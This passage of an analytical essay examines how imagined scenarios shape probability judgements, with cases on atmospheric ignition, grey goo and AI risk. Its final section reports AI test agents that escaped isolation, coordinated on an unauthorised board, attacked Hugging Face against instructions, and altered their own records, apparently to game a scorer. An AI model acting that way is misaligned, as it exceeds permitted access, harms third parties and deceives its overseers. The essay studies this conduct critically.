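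That July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension, so participants rated the more detailed event over three times as likely.

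Different forecasters answered the two questions, so none of them contradicted himself, and we cannot tell from the figures which group was further from the truth. Those who read about Poland may have been too impressed by the story. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who read about a cause and its effect first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and do not lower this figure enough to allow for the cause not occurring. That seems plausible, but those who did not read about Poland may have guessed too low because they overlooked an obvious way for relations to break down, and a scenario could correct that mistake.

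Critics have argued that the students misunderstood the question about Linda. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first statement to mean that she is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first statement, and 57 per cent of 75 students still rated the second as more likely. However, people make the mistake much less often when they are asked how many members of a group fit each description, so the wording does matter.

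A later replication had mixed results. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tested 1,032 people on the descriptions of Linda and of a man called James, having published their plan in advance. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an online record of replications. So the mistake is real, but it depends on the story, and added detail doesn't necessarily make a story more convincing. The replication also used character sketches, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect for forecasts.

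### Experiments on imagining an event

Just picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, although they did not predict a better win-loss record.

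Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no difference. If they had been responding to reasons, explaining the event should have had some effect. Carroll thinks they relied on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

If he is right, an event that is hard to picture should seem less likely after people have tried to picture it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by asking people to imagine catching a disease. Some read about easy-to-imagine symptoms, such as headaches, and others about hard-to-imagine ones, such as an inflamed liver. People who could easily imagine the disease thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine it thought they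 were less likely to.

This should worry optimists about AI as much as pessimists. A slow loss of economic power to machines is harder to picture than the drones at the end of *AI 2027*, so readers may take it less seriously than they should. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* similarly argues that familiar sequences of events are often easier to imagine than unprecedented ones.

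Imagining an event repeatedly can also make it seem more plausible. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* reports a small experiment in which participants imagined some future events many times and others only a few times. On average, they rated the often-imagined events as more detailed (3.70 against 3.03) and more plausible (2.93 against 2.60), although they had learned nothing about those events in the meantime. Someone who has spent years imagining the same AI catastrophe, or a cure for cancer, should probably allow for this effect when judging how plausible it is.

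The participants in such studies usually know that they have only imagined the event. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, argues that the part of memory that links things together does not register whether an image was seen or imagined. An imagined car crash can then make car crashes come to mind more easily, much as a real one would. Her explanation is a hypothesis about how the mind is built, but if it is correct, readers cannot avoid this effect just by remembering that a story is invented.

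However, people do not judge by vividness alone. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen if it fits what they know about their own lives. Imagining can even improve people's judgement if it accompanies facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 experiment by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who found that people perceived the risks of the pandemic better when they received facts about them and also imagined the consequences.

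### Generalising from fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They knew the films were invented, but they treated them as a starting point for discussing what real machines would do. A writer chooses the events in a film, usually to keep an audience interested, so unlike real cases, they are not evidence of what would happen outside the film.

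The warning also applies to comforting stories. Seeing people defeat machines in several films is not evidence that they could do so in reality. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book is not evidence for their conclusion either.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) distinguish two kinds of causes that change how much people worry about a threat. An *intrinsic* cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report on climate damage. An *extrinsic* cause, such as a gripping film, changes how much people worry without supplying evidence. Agar and Vilaça think Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, has made people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change. This is a conjecture, since they do not try to estimate how much people should worry about either threat.

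They also accept that a film could happen to bring people's worry closer to the right level. Even so, the viewers would not have gained any warrant, like someone who sets a stopped clock by guesswork and gets the time right.

Agar and Vilaça treat the *Terminator* story more usefully when they examine one of its steps, Skynet's launch of nuclear missiles. They argue that a language model is very unlikely to find the launch codes in its internet training text or work them out from it. This is a good objection to one way of getting the codes, but it does not rule out a system deceiving an officer who has them, or doing great harm without nuclear weapons.

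### Which details help

The launch codes are a useful detail because the story depends on a machine getting them, and someone can investigate whether it could. Both conditions matter. A reader can check a thriller's London streets on a map, but their accuracy doesn't make the plot more credible if it would work equally well in Paris. In van Inwagen's scene, the cheering crowd makes the transparent iron more vivid but no more credible. A description of how its atoms are arranged to let light through would be dull to read, but a physicist could check it for mistakes.

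To see how a detail can help, suppose the power grid scenario has three steps, with invented probabilities. The AI system gains access to the grid's controls (50 per cent), uses them to shut off the power (80 per cent, given the first step), and defeats the operators' attempts to restore it (80 per cent, given the first two). The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

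The author now adds that the system gains access through the connection that engineers use for remote maintenance. By the conjunction rule, this detail cannot make the story more probable, and it probably makes it less so. But it gives an engineer something to check. If she finds that the company has already given the system that connection, the first step is no longer in doubt and the story's probability rises to 64 per cent. If there is no such connection, this version of the story is false, and the author has to find another way for the system to gain access. Either way, they learn something that they would not have learned if the author had added rain on the control room windows instead.

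So the support comes from checking the details. Adding a detail that nobody can yet check, such as one about the motives of a machine that does not exist, only makes the story less likely to be true.

### Many paths to one outcome

Each particular way in which an amateur might lose to Carlsen is very unlikely, but he will almost certainly lose. An outcome that can come about in many ways may be probable even if every story about it is improbable. If there are *n* independent routes to it, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

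1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an outcome can come about by twenty independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 46 per cent. A critic who shows that one route has a 3 per cent chance has therefore not shown that the outcome is unlikely, let alone impossible.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios tend to give too much weight to an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone who hears a detailed plan for keeping AI under control may therefore be too confident in it, because she can picture each step going well but not all the odd ways it might go wrong.

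A defender of the AI scenario can claim 46 per cent from twenty stories only if she has a reason to give each route 3 per cent and the routes are substantially different. Stories that differ only in the day of the week on which the system takes over the grid count as one route.

The routes may also share a step. Suppose that all twenty require an AI system to acquire a dangerous goal, that this has a 10 per cent chance, and that each route has a 3 per cent chance only if it happens. The chance of the outcome is then 10 per cent of 46 per cent, or about 4.6 per cent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 10 per cent. A sceptic therefore does better to look for a step that all the routes share than to multiply the probabilities along one of them. For example, the technical plateau that Cappelen and colleagues describe would block every route that needs an extremely powerful system.

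## How to tell a supported possibility from a stipulated one

A sceptic looking for a step that every route to a catastrophe shares first has to break the scenarios into steps. A defender has to do the same to show that her scenario is supported by more than her own assertion. The four views disagree about how much imagination can show, but together they suggest a series of checks that the sceptic and the defender could both use.

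### Seven checks

Suppose a friend claims that someone could cycle from Paris to Amsterdam, about 500 kilometres, within 24 hours. To support this, she describes a fit rider who averages 25 kilometres an hour on dry, open roads and stops for six hours to eat and sleep. Her story contains a mistake that is easy to miss, which the last of these checks reveals.

| Check | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
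| 1. State the sense of "possible", with a date if the claim is practical | All four views, since each is about a particular sense |
| 2. List everything that is true only because the author says so | Kung, who separates what people picture from what they stipulate |
| 3. Ask whether the conclusion is on that list, perhaps in other words | Traynor, who forbids stipulating the conclusion |
| 4. Look for independent support for each step | Kung, van Inwagen, Fischer and Katzav, who differ about how much support is enough |
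| 5. If the argument starts from an imagined event, ask whether an opponent would grant it | Traynor, and Hawke for the materials of a story |
| 6. Compare rival explanations of that event | Traynor, and Biggs and Wilson |
| 7. Check that all the steps can hold together | Betz, who requires consistency with everything people know, and Hawke |

The first three checks need only careful reading, and a reader who finds the conclusion among the stipulations can stop there.

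The friend's claim is practical, so it would not help her to point out that no law of physics forbids the ride. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, argues that enthusiasts often overlook this difference between physical and practical possibility and assume that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow.

She stipulates the rider's speed, the state of the roads and the length of the stop, none of which is the conclusion. If she had instead described a rider "fit enough to get there in a day", she would have assumed what she wanted to show.

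For the fourth check, she could look for an actual instance, a close likeness, an accepted theory or a calculation. She has an actual instance of the speed, because the best riders in 24-hour races cover well over 500 kilometres. The views differ most on this check. Kung would let her rely on a mental picture for a simple step, such as a bicycle fitting through a gate, while van Inwagen would want much more if the step were far from experience. The fifth and sixth checks do not apply, because she is not inferring anything from an imagined event.

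She fails the seventh check. At 25 kilometres an hour, the ride takes 20 hours, and the six-hour stop brings the journey to 26. The rider could keep up that speed or stop for that long, but he could not do both and arrive within a day.

This shows that her story fails, but it doesn't show that the journey is impossible, since a rider who stops for only three hours would arrive in time. More generally, a scenario that fails a check leaves its conclusion unsupported. To show that the conclusion is impossible, a critic needs a fact that rules out every version of the story.

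### Why possible steps may not be possible together

A coin that someone is about to toss could land heads, and it could land tails, but it could not land both on the same toss. If ◇ stands for "it is possible that", then ◇*H* and ◇*T* are both true, but ◇(*H* and *T*) is false. In terms of possible worlds, the coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others, but there is no world in which it does both.

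The steps must also be checked together, because steps that are compatible in pairs can conflict as a group. If a bench has room for two, any two of three friends can sit on it, but all three cannot. Someone who checked only the pairs would find no conflict and wrongly conclude that all three fit.

Because writers of scenarios support each step separately, they can easily overlook conflicts between steps. In a thriller, for example, a conspiracy may be small enough to keep its secret in one chapter but large enough to bribe every official in the next. To avoid this mistake, the writer has to describe one situation in which every step holds, and then check whether the steps conflict over things such as time, energy or secrecy.

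### Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear bomb

During the Second World War, physicists took seriously the possibility that a nuclear bomb would destroy all life on Earth. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and also releases energy. Edward Teller then suggested that a bomb's heat might also fuse the hydrogen in air and water, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). In an account quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, also worried about the nitrogen in the air.

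The physicists needed to know whether the bombs they were planning could ignite the actual atmosphere, which is a practical question. But if they could show that the laws of physics ruled it out, that would answer the practical question as well. The scenario has four steps:

1. The bomb makes a region of air so hot that nuclei fuse.
2. Fusion heats this air faster than the air loses energy.
3. The surplus heats the surrounding air enough for the process to repeat.
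4. The reaction spreads through the whole atmosphere.

Someone who pictures a wall of fire racing away from the bomb has stipulated, probably without noticing, the second step, which is that the fire always gains more energy than it loses. That step is close to the conclusion, since such a fire will keep burning.

In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examined this step in a report for Los Alamos. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. The surrounding air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The three physicists calculated a safety factor,

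*S* = energy lost / energy gained.

If *S* is greater than 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts. They also treated the nuclei as targets with an area of 2 barns (a barn is 10^−28 square metres) and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. Other physicists had measured how nitrogen reacts with neutrons and found that the effective area peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

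Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and *S* fell to 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or about 116 billion degrees. Since the energy gained is proportional to the target area, an area of about 3.2 barns would have made the gains equal the losses at that temperature.

But no bomb could make enough air that hot. The particles from each reaction would carry their energy out of a small region, so the hot region would have to be a sphere more than 50 metres in radius. To heat it, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material completely and put all the energy into the air. The project's Trinity bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

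In a larger hot region, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy. A small region loses the particles that should keep the reaction going. The seventh check matters here because a person could imagine a region that avoids either loss without noticing that avoiding one makes the other worse.

An argument from an imagined observation would not have helped. Someone could imagine watching a fireball grow without limit and infer that the air was burning, but a physicist who expected the fireball to lose energy faster than the burning released it would deny that it could grow like that. At Trinity, James Conant, one of the officials in charge of wartime science, saw a flash so much longer and brighter than he had expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. It was soon clear that a better explanation was that he had underestimated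 how bright the bomb would be.

### What the calculation left open

The 1946 report came a year after the Trinity test, so the physicists relied on earlier calculations when they decided to go ahead. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Konopinski had shown that ignition could not happen, and Fermi jokingly took bets just before the test on whether it would destroy the world. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had had to extrapolate further from known facts. This comparison helped Teller's case, since he was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time.

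Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and they wanted more research because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. They also warned that even if a reaction died out within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide.

The physicist Percy Bridgman raised a broader doubt in 1946, before an underwater bomb test. He thought even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so far beyond past experience. Van Inwagen says something similar about remote possibilities, but this ignorance worried Bridgman more because the test was about to happen.

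He was right that experts can overlook a reaction. The hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Suppose a safety calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The risk of disaster is then at least one in a million, even if the calculation puts it at zero. These figures are invented, but they show why a very small calculated risk may be a poor guide to the actual risk.

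In 1959, the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported a real figure of about this size. She wrote that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in a 1975 warning about nuclear weapons. Inside Science reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

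Bethe was talking about physical possibility. In 1942 ignition was still epistemically possible, so the physicists could sensibly have given it a probability until they did the calculations.

In an article first published in 1946, Bethe (2020) also gave an argument that did not depend on the radiation calculation. He compared the material around an exploding bomb with the centre of an ordinary star, which he put at about 20 million degrees. The material around the bomb is much cooler, so nuclear reactions there should be even less frequent than in stars. This is good support by likeness because temperature largely determines how fast such reactions go.

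The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is a less relevant comparison. It released about 120 million megatons of energy, far more than any bomb, and did not ignite the atmosphere. But that energy spread through an enormous mass of rock, which never became as hot as the inside of a nuclear explosion. So the impact shows that a huge release of energy is not enough for ignition, but it provides little evidence about whether extreme heat would be.

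In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory asked what it would take to start such a reaction. They concluded that nothing could start one in the Earth's actual atmosphere or oceans. An ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as real seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded. This result is more useful than a simple "no" because it also shows how far the actual world is from one in which the catastrophe could happen.

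### Drexler's self-replicating assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would build things by moving reactive molecules into precise positions. *Nanotechnology* (Baum 2003) summarises his hopes for it, which included manufacturing without pollution and something close to immortality. Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. The scenario in which escaped replicators turn the living world into copies of themselves became known as "grey goo".

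Drexler illustrated the power of replication with a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours the population doubles 36 times, so one device becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. In less than two days, the devices would outweigh the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the devices never run short of materials or energy. Drexler pointed out that they would use up their supply of chemicals long before then.

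The grey goo scenario depends on four stipulations:

1. A machine can build complicated objects by positioning molecules.
2. It can build a working copy of itself.
3. It can get its materials and energy from the open environment.
4. It spreads faster than anything can stop it.

Someone who defines an assembler as a machine that can build anything has already assumed the second step, because "anything" includes another assembler. To avoid this, she has to say which molecules the machine can position and which reactions it can carry out.

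Living cells are molecular machinery that copies itself and finds its own food, and bacteria can double in number in about twenty minutes. Self-replicating molecular machines are therefore possible in a broad sense. Their replication need not end in catastrophe, since bacteria run out of food and other organisms eat them. But Drexler proposed machines that work very differently from cells, so he needed further support for the claim that they were possible.

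### Drexler's dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for helping to discover a new form of carbon, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would need "magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. In his view, real fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place, because they would be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they were moving would bond to them.

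Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal later that year. In 2003 he wrote Smalley two open letters, and in December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to one another. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, also build things without fingers.

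This answers the objection about single atoms, but Smalley then used the comparison with enzymes against Drexler. If assemblers work like enzymes, Smalley argued, they need water, and they cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. If they work without water, Drexler has to explain chemistry that nobody knows how to do. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together at the right angle, and engineers would choose reactions that worked under those conditions. Smalley doubted that more than a few such reactions existed, and he thought Drexler was living in a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them.

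Smalley's complaint was much like Kung's complaint about stipulation. Drexler had some independent support, though. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom on a very cold surface, so at least one reaction can be carried out by positioning the reactants. Drexler also had a sound theoretical reason to think that small machines would be fast. If a moving part is a million times shorter but moves at the same speed, it can complete a million times as many strokes per second. But neither the experiment nor the speed argument shows that such a machine could perform the long series of different reactions it would need to copy itself.

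Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids with hardly any water. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but none had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water.

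Both men also inferred too much from what the other had not provided. Smalley said that by failing to supply a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly admitted that the idea could not work, but an unsupported proposal may still be possible. Drexler suggested that Smalley's reliance on a bad objection might lead people to suspect that nobody had a good one. Even if nobody did, the proposal might still be impossible. Drexler also thought Smalley feared for research funding, and Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children, but either charge could be true without affecting whether the chemistry would work.

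Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. A US National Research Council committee published one in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates and speeds such manufacturing could achieve. In Betz's terms, this leaves the assembler as a merely articulated possibility, neither verified nor falsified.

### The retreat from grey goo

By 2003, Drexler was describing desktop nanofactories, which were quite different from free-living replicators. They would build large products, including more nanofactories, from parts that conveyors carried to them, and would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil describes another safeguard, proposed by Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle. A central computer would broadcast instructions to trillions of assemblers, none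 of which stored the whole program, so people could stop replication by switching off the broadcast. The Foresight Institute's guidelines also prohibited unrestricted self-replication.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing did not require free-living replicators. They thought people could still build dangerous ones, but only with great difficulty and for little benefit. They considered weapons made by nanofactories a more serious worry. Drexler therefore stopped suggesting that grey goo was a likely accident, but he did not say it was impossible.

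The seventh check helps explain why the scenario lost credibility. A nanofactory works because engineers supply it with purified materials, power and instructions. A living cell can survive in soil or seawater because its chemistry suits those surroundings. Grey goo would have to do precise dry chemistry, like a nanofactory, while feeding on wet, dirty and varied material, like a cell. Drexler's designs give some support to the possibility of the first ability, and the existence of cells supports the possibility of the second, but neither supports the possibility of combining them.

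An imagined discovery would not fill this gap. Suppose biologists find tiny, unfamiliar particles multiplying in a lake. A dry mechanical assembler would explain this, but an unknown or engineered microbe would explain it much better, because microbes already multiply in lakes. If the imagined particles instead consist of gears and conveyors, Smalley will deny that anyone could find them.

### Nordmann's complaint about "if" and "then"

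People were discussing what to do about assemblers while chemists still disagreed about whether anyone could make one. Nordmann warns against this "if and then" reasoning, in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". In one of his examples, the "if" is that molecular manufacturing may be achievable within 20 to 50 years, and the "then" is that societies must prepare for an age of global abundance.

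*Against nanoethics* applies the complaint to molecular nanotechnology, and Drexler's debate with Smalley contains an example. Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that a country that failed to develop it would in effect be disarming itself. That follows only if people can develop it, which was the point in dispute. Smalley found a similar assumption among students. After reading thirty of their essays on nanotechnology, he said that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible and that most of the students were deeply worried about them.

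Nordmann does not object to conditional statements as such. He accepts, for example, that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. It doesn't follow that someone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder. The conditional has the form "if *A*, then we must do *B*", and deriving "we must do *B*" from it also requires showing that *A* is true, or at least likely enough to matter.

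He also has the practical worry that people will spend their limited time for ethical questions on incredible futures while existing technologies cause problems. He contrasts these futures with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

Nordmann is right about the logic, but it is hard to know in advance which futures are incredible. One of his examples is devices that let paralysed people spell words using electrodes. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the minutes of a workshop included a suggestion that it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no trend leading from such devices to speech-like communication. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that turned a paralysed person's attempts to speak into words at rates of 62 and 78 a minute, roughly half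 the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann could fairly answer that these implants detect attempts to move the mouth rather than thoughts. Still, thinking about the privacy of brain signals in 2007 would not have been a waste of time.

Nordmann also criticises Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within fifty years because any scenario without it makes a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann takes Bostrom to be inferring from uncertainty that both outcomes are equally probable. But Bostrom's words do not imply that they are equally probable, and twenty years later few people would call the possibility incredible.

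The atmospheric ignition case suggests a more general reply, that an unproven "if" can justify finding out more even when it does not justify acting as though the thing will happen. In 1942, nobody had shown that a bomb could ignite the air, so a strict reader of Nordmann might have told Teller to worry about something real. But the calculation was sensible, because it took little effort and nobody could have done it after the catastrophe. If a review costs 1 million dollars and a disaster would cost 1 trillion, the review is worth its cost if it has more than a one in a million chance of preventing the disaster.

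Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, explain why waiting is not always an option. They argue that new technology could have such large consequences that people have an absolute duty to anticipate them, although the processes it sets off may be too complex to predict. They think people could lose control of these processes even if nobody ever builds Drexler's assemblers. This duty seems too strong, since they admit that people cannot fulfil it, but people can still examine a particular scenario before doing something irreversible.

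Others defend a limited role for speculation. Grunwald argues in *Explorative Nanophilosophy* that it has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not treat it as applied ethics. According to *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, speculation can also raise questions that people might otherwise never ask. Nordmann could accept much of this, since he too wants people to find out which new capabilities they might actually face before debating how to regulate them.

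Nobody can investigate every possibility, so the remaining disagreement is about which ones deserve the effort. Hansson's symmetry tests remove some of them. Teller's question passed an additional test, because physicists already knew that fusion powers the stars and that the bomb would produce extreme heat. If he had instead asked whether the explosion would wake a giant asleep under New Mexico, the stakes might have been as high, but physicists would have had nothing to calculate.

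## What tests and incidents show about the imagined AI catastrophe

Physicists settled Teller's question about the atmosphere with a calculation. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI systems, but people have seen such systems misbehave, and whatever has happened is possible. We can divide the AI scenario into five steps and ask what evidence supports each one. Some steps are supported by actual instances. Others are supported only by a contrived test, in which researchers set up an artificial situation to see what a system does, or by an analogy with something else that happened. A step with none of this support is a stipulation.

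| Step | Best support so far | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. An AI system has a goal its makers did not intend | Actual instance, if investigators have inferred the motive correctly | A goal that outlasts a single task |
| 2. It acts against its instructions | Actual instance | Nothing, for the bare possibility claim |
| 3. It gets into outside systems | Actual instance for a software company, analogy for a power grid | An instance involving infrastructure that people need |
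| 4. It keeps control and nobody can stop it | Stipulation | An instance, a realistic test or a well-supported theory |
| 5. It harms humanity at large | Calculations about the means, and a stipulation that an AI system uses them | A way for the system to get and use those means |

The actual instances come mainly from two incidents in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the first incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had given these agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

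In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator access to one group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

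OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examine the agents' messages and records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

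The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in the target program. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher after a third objected that this would manipulate people. As far as the investigators could find, no agent tried to alert a human.

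The second and third steps of the scenario therefore no longer depend on imagination, at least if they claim only that "an AI system could break into another organisation's computers against its instructions". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that it never meant to release, so the attack is limited evidence about products on sale. But OpenAI built and ran that model, so the claim holds for a system that existed, under conditions that a company created.

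The third step is weaker for a power grid. Human hackers have reached the controls of a grid in Ukraine, and AI agents have now done some of what human hackers do, in an attack on one company. The analogy is fairly good for getting in, since both attacks went through computer networks, but we can infer little from it about what would happen once operators started working the switches by hand.

### What the agents were after

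The first step concerns a goal, which nobody can observe directly. When Wijk and colleagues write of what the agents "believed" and were "motivated" by, the words can describe a pattern in what the agents wrote and did, without implying any inner life. The investigators still had to infer that pattern from the records, and there were two possible explanations.

In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They were like a student who already has the answers but fears that the teacher will ask to see the working. In July, Fortune (2026) had given the more obvious explanation, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

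Several facts favour the second explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had no need to steal it. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to reject answers reached in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Many of them also had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are like this, by accident. Finally, agents put a great deal of work into altering the records of their own actions, which would have been useless if they had needed only an answer.

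Wijk and colleagues also had AI software classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Since nearly every agent showed both interests, these counts do little to show which explanation is right. The software classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. Fortune's explanation was therefore probably right about some of the agents and incomplete about the rest.

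The investigators acknowledged several weaknesses in this analysis. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not check the classification of motives in detail. They also could not run the research model again to see how it behaved on solvable tasks, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behaviour.

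### Comparing this with an imagined case

The reasoning of Wijk and colleagues has the same form as the earlier inference about an imagined system that behaves well only in front of a notice. In that scenario, though, a hidden goal became the best explanation only after some convenient facts were added, such as the picture of a camera. Wijk and colleagues could not add facts, so if the records had shown that the agents had no way of producing the answers, Fortune's explanation would have looked better, whatever the investigators preferred.

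They could also find out that they were wrong by reading more transcripts, which an imagined event could not have provided. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 that covered nearly all the agents on the message board. From the larger set they learned that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' plan was actually an agent's name.

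The imagined tests supported at most the claim that an AI system could have a hidden goal, whereas the investigation is evidence that these agents actually pursued an aim nobody intended. If Wijk and colleagues have misread the agents' motive, the first step loses some of its support, but the second and third do not, because the agents attacked Hugging Face whatever their motive was.

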